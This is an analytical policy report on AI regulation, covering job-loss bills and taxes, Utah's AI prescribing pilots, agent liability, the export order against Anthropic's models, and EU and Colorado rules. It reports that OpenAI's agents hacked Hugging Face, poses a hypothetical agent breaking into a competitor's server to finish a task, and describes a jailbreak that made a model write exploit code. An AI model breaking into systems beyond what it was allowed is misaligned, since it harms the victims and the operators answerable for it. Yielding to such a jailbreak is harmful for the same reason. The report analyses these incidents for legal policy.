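AI has probably hurt some groups, especially young people entering exposed occupations, but it has not yet caused a visible fall in overall employment. CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* reported the same view among economists in October. Most legislators expect AI to displace workers, but they are writing rules without good measurements of how much it does.

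### Who would have to do what

The main proposals put their duties or costs on employers, governments, AI companies and owners of data centres. Almost none targets a model.

| Measure | Target | Assumption | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York layoff-notice question | Employers that file mass-layoff notices | Workers move on | In use since 2025 |
| California SB 951 | Employers that order mass layoffs | Workers move on | Signed September 2026 |
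| New York AI Labor Information Act | Employers with more than 50 staff, and all listed companies | Neither; it collects data | Passed June 2026; awaiting signature in early September |
| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | Listed companies and federal agencies | Neither; it collects data | Stalled in Congress |
| Economy of the Future Commission Act | A new federal commission | Neither; it orders estimates | Introduced in both houses |
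| National Workforce Transition Fund Act | Owners of AI data centres, who pay; workers, who benefit | Workers move on | Introduced July 2026 |
| Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act | Government, through unemployment benefits | Workers move on, but slowly | Introduced October 2026 |
| AI Tax and Work Protection Act | AI companies | Allows for lasting job loss | Introduced August 2026 |
| Make AI Work for Americans Act | AI and digital advertising companies | Mostly that workers move on | Introduced September 2026 |

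The federal bills lapse when this Congress ends in January, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. World Journal reported that Republicans have largely followed President Trump's hands-off approach, but several of the data bills have Republican sponsors.

### Asking employers

New York first tried disclosure, through the notice that employers must file with the state before mass layoffs. Since early 2025 the form has included a checkbox for whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed, and employers that tick it must name the technology. None of the more than 160 companies that filed notices in the first year, including Amazon and Goldman Sachs, ticked the box, an agency spokesperson confirmed to Bloomberg Law for *AI-Related Layoffs Test New York's Ability to Track Job Losses* (2026).

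A second National Law Review article considered two explanations: AI was not contributing to mass layoffs in New York, or employers were not reporting it. The second is more plausible, at least for some firms, because employers elsewhere were attributing tens of thousands of job cuts to AI in the same period. Employers have a reason to tell investors about AI, because it suggests efficiency, but they gain nothing by ticking a box on a government form that invites questions. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer whom Giella interviewed, said that "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox" without clear guidance on what counts and whether an answer is mandatory.

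California's SB 951 requires more. If a mass layoff results "in whole or in substantial part" from automation, the employer must state how many jobs are affected, which functions the technology will take over, and what type of technology it is, according to the signed text reproduced on GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026). The state will publish quarterly totals. The National Law Review's *California Amends Cal/WARN Act to Require AI and Automation Disclosures* gives a start date of 1 January 2027. Giella gives July 2027, but the signed text contains no delayed start.

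The bill was much stronger when Reyes introduced it. The versions on CalMatters' *SB 951* (2026) show that it first required 90 days' notice, applied to layoffs of 25 workers or a quarter of the workforce, and gave displaced workers at larger firms first claim on other jobs there. It also required notice when an employer permanently stopped hiring for an occupation because of AI. The final law drops all of this. It keeps the existing threshold of 50 layoffs in 30 days at a site with at least 75 employees and orders a study of hiring by 2028.

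Dropping the hiring notice matters most, because the best American evidence of harm concerns young people whom firms may never have hired, and layoff notices don't count them. New York's AI Labor Information Act would come closer to measuring this harm by requiring annual estimates of how many positions were left unfilled because of AI, and how many workers were displaced, hired or given different hours. The penalty for not reporting would be up to $500 a day, or $182,500 for a full year, which a large bank could easily afford. In September lawmakers were still urging Governor Kathy Hochul to act on it, according to *New York lawmakers push Hochul to act on AI workforce legislation* (2026). Connecticut's layoff notices have also included a question about AI since October.

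The federal AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, a bill from Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Mark Warner, would require reports within 30 days of the end of each quarter. The reports would cover layoffs, hiring, unfilled positions and retraining, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Unveil Bill Requiring AI Layoff Reporting*. Hawley justified the bill by citing a projection from "experts" of 10–20% unemployment, the same range Amodei had given (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2025). CIO Dive described the draft as covering employees laid off "largely" because of AI.

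The statistics will depend on the wording of these tests. Suppose a bank closes a department of 100 people, and its managers attribute about 30% of the decision to AI and the rest to falling demand and a merger. The bank would have to report under New York's proposed test, which covers displacement due "in whole or in part" to AI. It would probably not report under a test that used "largely". Under California's test, its lawyers could defend either reporting or not reporting. An earlier version of SB 951 covered only layoffs "caused in whole" by automation, so almost no employer would have had to report any.

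### Studying the problem

The *Economy of the Future Commission Act of 2026*, from Warner and the Republican Mike Rounds, would set up a commission instead of adopting either assumption. Within seven months, the commission would estimate how AI will change employment after five and ten years, state its confidence in that estimate, and estimate whether AI will raise or lower federal revenue. After 13 months, it would recommend changes to education, unemployment insurance and taxes. Jay Obernolte and Sara Jacobs introduced a House version (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Rep. Obernolte, Rep. Jacobs Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Prepare American Workers*, 2026).

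The commission would break its estimates down by industry. This works for call centres, which are largely their own industry, but junior accountants and programmers work in nearly every industry, so industry totals could hide a sharp fall in their numbers. A discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act takes the better approach of counting by occupation. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, the Labor Department would publish yearly forecasts of at least 15 sensitive occupations for two, four and eight years ahead, and later score the forecasts' accuracy.

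Congress has no agreed estimate of either the job losses or the lost revenue. Critics could fairly call a commission a way to postpone decisions, but seven months is short by government standards.

### Paying for the transition

Warner's *National Workforce Transition Fund Act of 2026* sensibly would not require workers to show that AI was the sole or main reason they lost a job. The Labor Department would instead use indicators such as unemployment claims, wage records and entry-level hiring to choose priority groups, which include recent graduates facing a weak job market. A federal programme for workers displaced by imports required officials to find that trade had contributed to a layoff, and a similar finding would be even harder to make for AI.

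The fund relies heavily on the first assumption. It would help people move into "in-demand" occupations, which presumes that such occupations will exist and last long enough to make the training worthwhile. According to PolicyRisk, the fund and most of its programmes would end five years after enactment. Senator Ron Wyden's bill also treats the shock as temporary, though possibly severe. It would raise the maximum duration of unemployment benefits from 26 weeks to 52 when unemployment reaches 8.5%.

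Warner wants to raise the money without "taxing artificial intelligence usage or innovation directly". A companion bill, the *Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act of 2026*, would exclude AI data centres from bonus depreciation, a rule that lets a company deduct the full cost of equipment in the year of purchase. The Treasury would pass the extra revenue to the fund each year.

Much of that extra revenue is tax that companies would have paid later anyway. For example, a company might buy $1 billion of servers every year, pay 21% tax on its profits, and now have to spread each deduction evenly over five years. In the first year it deducts $200 million instead of $1 billion and pays $168 million more tax. But each year's servers also bring deductions that cut its tax by $42 million in each of the next four years. The extra revenue therefore falls to $126 million in the second year,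 $84 million in the third and $42 million in the fourth, and reaches zero in the fifth. The fund would be well financed if data-centre construction keeps growing quickly, but would run short if it levels off.

### Taxing the replacement

A tax on automation could replace lost revenue as well as pay for retraining. In the United States, payroll taxes fund Social Security and Medicare, the federal pension and health programmes for older people. They take 15.3% of most wages, split equally between employer and worker, which comes to $15,300 on a salary of $100,000. If a firm replaces that worker with an AI service costing $20,000 a year, it pays no payroll tax on the service. The tax needed to make up the difference depends on how much the worker earns afterwards.

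| The worker's next job | Payroll tax lost | Tax needed on the $20,000 service |
|---|---|---|
| Pays $100,000 | $0 | None |
| Pays $70,000 | $4,590 | 23% |
| None | $15,300 | 76.5% |

If displaced workers find new jobs at similar pay, no special tax is necessary. If they don't, the tax rate needed to protect the revenue looks very high, but it would hardly discourage the firm from replacing the worker. The worker cost the firm $107,650, including its half of the payroll tax, while the AI service would cost $35,300, including the new tax. To protect the job as well as the revenue, a legislature would need a rate of more than 400%.

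The government recovers some money through corporate tax. If the firm keeps its entire saving of $87,650 as profit, it pays about $18,400 at the 21% rate, which is more than the lost payroll tax. But the worker would also have paid roughly $13,000 in federal income tax, so the Treasury still loses about $10,000. If competition forces the firm to pass the saving on to customers, the extra profit disappears, although customers have more to spend elsewhere. Corporate tax also doesn't go into the funds that payroll tax supports.

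Another weakness of a percentage tax is that AI prices tend to fall. If the service cost $5,000 a year, it would take a 306% tax to replace the same $15,300. Greg Casar's AI Tax and Work Protection Act would instead tax AI companies on the number of tokens, the fragments of text a model processes, and raise the rate when unemployment rises. The adjustable rate is a good idea because Congress wouldn't have to decide now which assumption is right. But unemployment also rises in ordinary recessions, and it can stay low while displaced workers take worse jobs. Companies could also cut their tax bill by using models that need fewer tokens for the same work.

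A tax on all AI use also falls on tutoring, medical research and other uses that replace nobody, but taxing more uses allows a lower rate. If only a tenth of AI spending replaced workers like the one in the example, a general tax of 7.65% would recover the lost payroll tax.

Senator Mark Kelly's Make AI Work for Americans Act combines an AI usage tax with a 5% tax on digital advertising revenue and a 50% tax on excess profits. Profits are easier to measure than displacement, but in the example most of the gain goes to the firm that replaced its worker, and the AI company receives only $20,000. Even if all of that were excess profit, a 50% tax would raise $10,000, about two-thirds of the lost payroll tax.

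Taxing firms that replace workers with AI would target the gain more accurately. Michelle Hinchey, the New York state senator behind the AI Labor Information Act, originally proposed such a tax but dropped it because it was unclear where the money would go. Oliver Roberts, a lawyer who worked on the revisions, objected that companies should not be penalised for becoming more productive. The tax would also give firms a much stronger reason to deny that AI caused a layoff, and would favour a new company that never employed anyone over an older one that did.

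### Forbidding the replacement

New York has gone much further for its own workforce. The LOADinG Act of 2024 and its amendments bar most of the state's public employers from using automated systems in ways that displace employees. The Manhattan Institute's *New York’s LOADinG Act*, which is critical of the law, explains that agencies may not give such a system any duty their employees currently perform, even if no one loses a job or pay. The legislature has since repealed the transparency rules that were the bill's original purpose.

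This law makes the most sense on the second assumption, that displaced workers cannot count on finding good new tasks. If they could, preserving their old tasks would waste money and slow public services, as the Manhattan Institute argues the law will. Public employers can operate this way because taxpayers fund them and they have few competitors. A private insurer under the same rule would lose customers to rivals in other states.

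### Do frontier safety laws cover job loss?

California's SB 53 does not cover job losses caused by AI, because lost wages are neither physical injuries nor property damage. Under the law, a developer would not have to report that its model had put a million people out of work.

The EU AI Act doesn't make clear whether mass unemployment counts as a systemic risk. Its definition of systemic risk includes foreseeable harm to "society as a whole", and Recital 110, in the preamble, mentions economic security, so a lawyer could argue that mass unemployment qualifies. But it is not among the four risks that developers following the European Commission's July 2025 code of practice must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The Act's rules on high-risk systems do cover AI that screens job applicants or helps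 decide whom to dismiss, but they protect workers from bad decisions by software, not from being replaced by it.

Lawmakers have good reasons to treat job losses separately from frontier AI. As Toner and Fist's warning about job losses implies, a call centre can run on a cheap model that no frontier law covers. The remedies also differ, because a developer can train a model to refuse requests about nerve agents and still sell it, but a model that refused to do office work would have few buyers. Frontier laws also place no duties on employers, who decide on layoffs.

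The case for addressing security risks and job losses together depends on the assumption that general systems can take most new tasks too. If so, the same advances in capability produce both, and a handful of developers will see them coming before thousands of employers do. No employer can hold back from automating on its own if its competitors are cutting costs. Casar, who sponsored both the superintelligence ban and the token tax, treats the security risks and the job losses as parts of one problem.

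The arguments for separating developers' rules from employers' rules are stronger for duties than for information. Developers can test which occupations their models could take over, and can see how customers use those models, long before a state office receives a layoff notice. The Great American draft would make some use of that knowledge. It puts safety rules for developers and layoff disclosures for employers in separate titles, but it would also fund benchmarks of how well AI can automate occupations and invite developers to share anonymised usage data. The sharing would be voluntary, and New York's empty checkboxes suggest that a voluntary scheme is likely to collect little.

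## Where do existing legal categories fail to fit?

Most existing law applies to general AI in principle. A clinic that uses a chatbot must still follow medical law, and a bank must still follow lending law. But many laws apply only if, for example, a maker has said what its product is for, a licensed person gave the advice, or somebody meant to break into a computer. With a general model, these conditions are often not met, even when the harm is familiar.

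### Intended purpose

Product-safety law usually starts from what a product is for. A kitchen knife and a scalpel are both sharp pieces of steel, but only the scalpel is a medical device, because its maker sells it for surgery. The American food and drug statute defines a device partly by its intended use, such as diagnosing or treating disease. The EU's medical device regulation calls this the *intended purpose* and defines it by what the maker states in the labels, instructions, advertising and clinical evaluation. The purpose then determines the tests, so the maker of a skin-cancer detector has to show that it detects skin cancer.

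The developer of a general chatbot names no medical purpose, and its terms may tell people not to rely on it for medical advice. The chatbot can therefore suggest a diagnosis for a rash without falling under the rules for an app sold only to diagnose rashes, even if it is worse at it than the app. This gives companies a reason to be vague, since they may avoid regulation by letting users discover the ability instead of advertising it.

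In the United States, the gap is smaller than it looks because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) doesn't have to accept a maker's account of what its product is for. FDA rules let the agency infer intended use from the product's design, or from the maker's knowledge that people use it for an unadvertised purpose. A developer that counts how many users ask about their symptoms has that knowledge. But the same reasoning could classify search engines as medical devices, and the FDA would have to decide what proof of safety to demand from a product that also has many nonmedical uses.

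European consumer-safety law also considers uses that a maker could reasonably foresee. That works for a ladder, because its maker can predict that people will stand on the top rung. But almost every use of a general model is foreseeable, and nobody can test them all. The AI Act avoids this problem for model providers by giving them duties that don't depend on a purpose. However, its rules for high-risk uses still don't cover a patient who uses a general chatbot for medical purposes at home, because no company chose that use.

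### Licensed professionals

A medical licence belongs to a person, who earns it through years of study, exams and supervised work, and the state can take it away. Software can pass the exams, but it has no career to lose, and a company can quickly replace the model behind a product. A faulty model also repeats its mistake everywhere people use it, not just among the patients of one practice, though a single correction can reach all those users too.

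Since August 2025, Illinois has barred AI from therapeutic communication with clients in therapy settings, according to Manatt Health's *Health AI Policy Tracker* (2025). Utah has been more permissive. KUER's *In its first year of work, Utah’s AI office* (2025) reported that no standard exists for licensing an AI product as a state licenses a person, so a Utah law on mental health chatbots sets out best practices, such as involving therapists in development.

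For prescriptions, Utah decided to suspend the licensing rules for selected companies. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can sign a *regulatory mitigation agreement*, in which the state promises not to enforce certain rules against one company for a limited time. The agency that regulates the industry must also agree, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

In January 2026, the company Doctronic began using AI to renew prescriptions in Utah under such an agreement. Its system asks the patient about side effects, allergies and other medicines, and can then renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It is not allowed to handle controlled substances, change a treatment or start a new one, and it must pass complicated cases to a physician.

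The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy published the contract as a *Draft Agreement* (2026), although the parties had signed it in October 2025. It waives only part of the law. The state's licensing division will not act against Doctronic for unlicensed practice as long as the company keeps to the terms, but injured patients can still sue and federal law still applies. The division also will not discipline a clinician who is listed as the "named prescriber" on a renewal without ever dealing with the patient, so a human name stays on the prescription. But the state now relies on its contract with the company to control the decision, and either side can end that contract at any time, for any reason.

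A second pilot, which Nolla Health began on 5 October, goes further because its AI issues new prescriptions. It treats only adults with mild to moderate acne, using eight creams and gels. Both pilots reduce physicians' involvement in stages.

| Stage | Doctronic (renewals) | Nolla (new acne prescriptions) |
|---|---|---|
| Physician approves before the pharmacy receives it | Every prescription, for the first 250 in each class of drug | Every prescription, for the first 100 patients |
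| Physician reviews afterwards | Soon after each renewal | Weekly, for the next 400 patients |
| Physician checks a sample | Random sample | At least 10%, once a month |

The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) describes the Doctronic stages, and the law firm Hooper Lundy's *Utah Launches Nation’s First State-Approved AI Prescription Refill Program* (2026) gives the figure of 250. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) describes Nolla's stages.

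This resembles how hospitals train young doctors, and it will catch common errors, but it is much less likely to catch rare ones. If physicians check 250 prescriptions and find no serious mistakes, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, at 95% confidence. For 100 patients, it could be as high as about 3%. A serious error in 1% of cases would be tolerable for acne cream but not for a blood-pressure drug that thousands of people take. Nolla's shorter first stage is therefore defensible because its drugs are mild, but the same schedule would not be justified for riskier medicines.

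Doctronic's application cited a study of 500 urgent-care consultations in which its treatment plan agreed with the clinician's 99.2% of the time. The company's chief executive co-wrote the study, and diagnosing a new complaint is a different task from deciding whether a long-standing prescription is still safe. Utah requires monthly reports with agreement rates for renewals and refusals, which should be better evidence.

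In April the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the Doctronic agreement only after the fact, and 11 of its 14 members recommended suspending this first pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce refused because physicians were still approving every renewal, and it told the board that writing such letters outside public meetings sidestepped the state's open-meetings law. But the department later dropped two drugs from the list. Nolla met the board before launching, and a physician chosen by the board oversees its reviews, according to HealthDay. John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, still doubts that AI can meet the standards that apply to human prescribers.

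Utah is now considering what should replace the temporary waivers. One option in a State of Utah presentation resembles a medical licence for software. The FDA would evaluate the AI's training, the state would monitor a "digital residency", and the licensing division would handle enforcement. Another option would keep AI permanently under a physician's supervision. The licence would do more to ease the doctor shortage that Utah gives as a reason for the pilots, but the state would need a way to decide when an updated model counts as a new applicant.

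### Responsibility for AI agents

In law, an *agent* is a person who acts for someone else, the principal, who is generally answerable for what the agent does within the job. An AI agent is not a legal person and cannot be sued or pay damages, so courts have to look for a person or company to hold responsible.

Responsibility is easy to assign when a business uses software to communicate with its customers. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about a discount. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

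Hacking by AI agents is harder to fit into existing law because the main US federal statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, mostly depends on intent. It covers people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation. When OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July, no employee seems to have meant them to break in. A prosecutor would have had a straightforward case against a person who did the same thing.

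A victim could sue for negligence, which doesn't require intent. But the victim would have to show that a company failed to take reasonable care, and nobody has settled what reasonable care means for an agent that works unsupervised for days. Much of the evidence would be in the company's logs. Courts in many states also limit negligence claims for purely financial loss, which is what a hacked business usually suffers.

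There may also be two companies to blame. Suppose a manufacturer rents an AI agent and asks it to find cheaper suppliers, and the agent breaks into a competitor's server to read its contracts. Each company can plausibly blame the other, since the manufacturer chose the task and decided which networks the agent could reach, while the developer trained a model that would commit a crime to complete it.

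The AI Agent Accountability Act, from Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Chris Murphy, and the CLAIM Act, from Democrat Lori Trahan, would create new rights to sue the operators and developers of AI agents over hacking incidents, according to Crowell & Moring. Allowing suits against both would make it harder for either to avoid liability by blaming the other.

The standard of fault matters more than the right to sue. Under strict liability, the victim would only have to prove that the agent broke in and caused the loss. That gives companies a strong reason to restrain their agents, but it also makes a careful operator liable when its agent does something nobody could have predicted. A negligence standard protects careful companies, but judges need a way to decide what counts as careful. A separate bill, Josh Gottheimer's Stop Rogue AI Act, might provide one by directing the National Institute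 of Standards and Technology to write standards for using agents securely.

Liability works best when a solvent company can pay for the losses, so neither standard helps much when the defendant is an anonymous criminal running a downloaded model or when the damage exceeds the company's assets.

### Use before release

Product law often begins to apply when a company sells a product or puts it into service. This made sense when a product that never left the factory could hurt only the people inside, whom workplace law protected. But a general model can write code, run experiments and use the internet while still inside the company. The Hugging Face break-in shows that such a model can harm outsiders without being sold.

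The AI Act's exemption for research and testing before release reflects the product approach. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 also depends on release, since it invites developers to give the government access to a model up to 30 days before releasing it. A developer that keeps its best model for its own research might never release it.

Governments already supervise dangerous work on private premises, such as nuclear plants and laboratories that handle deadly germs. Nothing in law prevents them from supervising companies' internal use of AI in a similar way, and SB 53's summaries of the risks from internal use are a modest start. In practice, supervision is difficult because officials learn about most internal use only from the company.

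### The export order against Anthropic

In June 2026 the US government wanted to stop access to a model already on the market, but no statute gave it an obvious way to do so. It turned to export controls, which let the Commerce Department require a licence before a company sends sensitive goods, software or technology abroad.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. Researchers at Amazon then found a *jailbreak*, a way around Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

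At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model. The requirement applied inside and outside the United States, and it covered the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

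The department used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that officials have fairly regularly used such letters to block sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), this letter cited two legal grounds. The first was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second was a regulation for cases where an item might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. The department applied this regulation to all foreigners, including Canadians.

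The weakest point was whether using a model counts as an export. Under the regulations, showing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States can be a "deemed export" to that person's country, but only if the company *releases* the technology. A Fable user gets answers to questions but never sees the weights or the code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat that exchange as a release. The department had itself advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend the law to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it.

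The government could have replied that access to a model may give away some of the technology, because a rival can send the model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers, a process called distillation. Harvard Law Review answers that engineers can also reconstruct source code from a finished program, with difficulty, yet the deemed-export rule excludes finished programs.

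Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considered the authority at least plausible and distinguished three things the government might control. Model weights fit the law best, but they never leave Anthropic's servers when a customer uses the model. Particular answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, might count as technology. A ban on all foreign access is the hardest to justify because it also covers harmless answers. That seems right, and such a ban was also the broadest reading of the letter, under which the models were shut down.

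The facts were in dispute too. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said that every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic has a stake in the result, but this is the right comparison to make, because a jailbreak adds little danger if an attacker can get the same help elsewhere. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export bureau, later told Congress that the order rested on the government's own assessment of the risk, as S&P Global (2026) reported. He also said it had not gone through the review by other departments that licence applications receive.

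On 18 June four members of Congress, in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), asked for the evidence behind the order and the criteria for lifting it. They included Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Ted Lieu, both sponsors of bills that would give the government emergency powers over AI. On 23 June a legal-technology company that relied on Fable sued to overturn the order. On 26 June the department let selected American organisations use Mythos again, and on 30 June it withdrew the controls on both models. Public access returned on 1 July. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, counts the shutdown as nineteen days, while others count eighteen, to the day of the withdrawal.

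In return, Anthropic promised to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on future releases. It also trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also refuses harmless coding requests more often. The withdrawal letter reserved the government's right to reimpose the licence requirement but set no criteria for doing so. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they ignore the voluntary process in the June executive order, which makes the process less voluntary than the order's text suggests.

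The R Street Institute, a think tank, argued that export controls work only where physical chokepoints exist. In this case, Anthropic's control of its servers was a sufficient chokepoint, because the models went offline within hours. The argument is much stronger for published weights, which nobody can take back.

A more basic problem was that nationality had little to do with the danger. Even if Anthropic could have checked passports, an American criminal could have kept using the jailbreak, while the company's foreign safety researchers would have lost access to the model they were trying to fix. The government needed a power to order repairs or suspend a product, with a chance for the company to reply. Days before the letter arrived, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a power to block dangerous releases.

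The Commerce Department has since deleted the only listed export control on AI model weights, a Biden-era measure that the Trump administration had never enforced, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The deletion took effect on 19 November. Without that control, a future order against a model would probably need another private letter.

### The case that existing law is enough

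Critics of new AI laws point out that existing law already prohibits fraud committed with a chatbot. In 2023 four US federal agencies, including the Federal Trade Commission, declared that their existing powers covered automated systems. Italy's data protection authority stopped ChatGPT using a privacy law adopted years before the product existed, and the Shanghai court convicted AlienChat's developers under ordinary obscenity law.

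Courts can also apply old legal concepts more broadly than was originally expected. In 2024 a federal court in California let a rejected job applicant pursue a discrimination claim against Workday, whose software screens candidates for employers, on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent. Legislatures can close small gaps without creating a new regulatory regime. For example, California now bars companies that develop or use AI from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

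Some apparent gaps in the law are decisions not to enforce it. Federal law restricts hiring practices that disadvantage a protected group without good reason, even if nobody meant to discriminate. This rule suits hiring software, which can reject older applicants without anyone intending it. But in April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give such cases low priority. Applicants can still sue, as the Workday case shows, though few of them know which program rejected them or how it treated other applicants.

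This argument is good for familiar harms to identifiable people but weaker for a disaster that hasn't happened yet, because fraud and negligence law mostly applies after somebody has been hurt. Those laws also give officials no power to test a model before release or to suspend it.

### Telling the gaps apart

Regulation can fail because of a missing rule, an inadequate regulator or a lack of information. A rule is missing if an official who knew everything that happened, inside and outside the company, still couldn't find a law the company broke or a power to stop it. If a suitable law exists but no agency has the authority, staff or will to apply it, the problem is the regulator. If both exist but officials found out too late, they lacked information.

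The law gave the official no power designed for suspending a dangerous model, so she would have had trouble with Fable even if she had known every detail of the jailbreak. Better information would still have helped, because developers and governments had no common scale for judging how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic and several other companies have begun drafting one.

There is a law against biased hiring software, but no federal agency is eager to use it. Doctronic falls under both a law and a licensing division, but nobody yet knows how often its AI makes a dangerous mistake. A temporary pilot is a sensible way to find out if it is large enough to detect such mistakes.

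The Hugging Face break-in involves more than one legal gap. A duty to report incidents could not have produced an earlier warning, because OpenAI itself noticed the activity late, but a duty to monitor agents might have. It is also unclear whether hacking law covers a break-in that no human intended, and only a court or a legislature can settle that.

A general chatbot that gives medical advice is the hardest to classify. The FDA may already have the power to regulate it as a medical device, in which case the gap exists because the agency is unwilling to use that power. The FDA could find out by bringing a case. If the court ruled that the agency lacked the power, Congress would have to pass a new law.

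## Is it enough to regulate how AI is used?

Under use-based regulation, a bank that ranks job applicants with AI must follow the same rules whether the ranking comes from one of the world's most capable models or from a simple formula. The EU has the most detailed law of this kind and Colorado has the leading American example, but neither is fully in force.

### How the EU sorts uses

The AI Act bans some uses of AI. For example, employers may not use it to read workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons, and nobody may build a face-recognition database by indiscriminately scraping photographs from the internet.

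A much larger class of uses is *high-risk*. It includes AI for hiring, education, credit, policing and critical infrastructure, as well as AI that performs a safety function in products such as medical devices and machinery. Software in one of the listed areas can be exempt if it does only a narrow procedural task. A program that puts every CV into the same format would probably be exempt, but one that ranks the applicants would not. In the lighter class, companies mainly have to be transparent, for instance by telling people that they are talking to a machine or by labelling a deepfake. The Act requires almost nothing for uses such as spam filters.

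The provider of the bank's ranking software has to meet most of the requirements before selling it. The provider must manage the risks, check the quality of the training data, document the system and design it so that a person can oversee it. The bank is the deployer, and Article 26 of the Act requires it to follow the provider's instructions, put a trained person with real authority in charge of oversight, and keep the system's logs for at least six months. It must also make sure the data it enters is relevant, and tell applicants that AI is involved in the decision. If the bank has reason to think the software is dangerous, it must stop using it and alert the provider and the authorities.

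The 2021 draft sorted systems by intended purpose, so the developer of a general model could have avoided the high-risk duties. A small company that turned the model into hiring software would have had to meet all of them, including duties about training data it had never seen.

Lawmakers noticed the problem before ChatGPT came out. Engler (2022), in *To Regulate General Purpose AI, Make the Model Move*, wrote that GPT-3, a language model, and Stable Diffusion, an image generator, were already prominent in the EU's debate. Engler thought the EU was paying too much attention to this new type of model and too little to how companies deploy high-risk AI. The final AI Act kept the classes of use and added a separate chapter of duties for providers of general-purpose models.

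That late addition took effect before most of the original plan did. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules. The Commission had proposed the delay mainly because the technical standards for complying with those rules were late. The table combines the Act's original timetable with the changes that National Law Review, the law firm VdA and the Slovenian regulator AKOS describe.

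| Rules | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| First set of banned uses | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Marking of AI-generated content by providers | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on AI that makes intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material | None; added in 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
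| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

For another year, a European bank can therefore use AI to rank applicants without having to meet any of the Article 26 duties, although data-protection and discrimination law still apply. The amendment also gives companies a wider legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

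### Colorado's second attempt

Colorado passed the first comprehensive state AI law in 2024 and repealed it before it took effect. According to Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026), the law would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. It would also have required deployers to run a risk-management programme and assess the effects of their systems every year. The replacement, SB 26-189, which Governor Jared Polis signed on 14 May 2026, contains none of these duties.

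The new law covers automated tools that "materially influence" an important decision about a person in education, employment, housing, finance, insurance, healthcare or essential government services. A bank in Denver that uses such a tool for hiring must tell applicants beforehand. If the bank rejects someone, it has 30 days to explain the decision and the tool's part in it. The applicant can then correct inaccurate data and ask for a review by a trained person with the authority to overrule the software. The bank can refuse this review if it isn't commercially reasonable, but rules the state adopted in November require specific evidence for that, according to National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026).

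The 2024 law would have made the bank check its own software for unfairness, whereas the new one helps individuals challenge decisions. The new law is useful to an applicant whose employment dates are wrong, but much less useful to a woman whose data is correct and who is ranked low because the software ranks most women low. She sees only her own result, not how the software ranks other women.

According to National Law Review's *Colorado’s New AI Act Targets Automated Decision-Making for Consequential Decisions* (2026), the law excludes a general-purpose language model if nobody has specifically configured or marketed it for consequential decisions and its usage policy prohibits using it for them. Suppose a manager at the bank pastes fifty CVs into an ordinary chatbot and asks for the best five. If the developer's terms forbid this, the chatbot may fall outside the law, and the bank might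 not have to tell applicants anything. The attorney general could argue that the manager's instructions configured the model for hiring.

In the EU, by contrast, a deployer that uses a general system for a high-risk purpose can become its provider, so the same bank might have to document a model it cannot inspect. Colorado's exclusion is the worse mistake because it rewards the bank for using a tool against its maker's advice.

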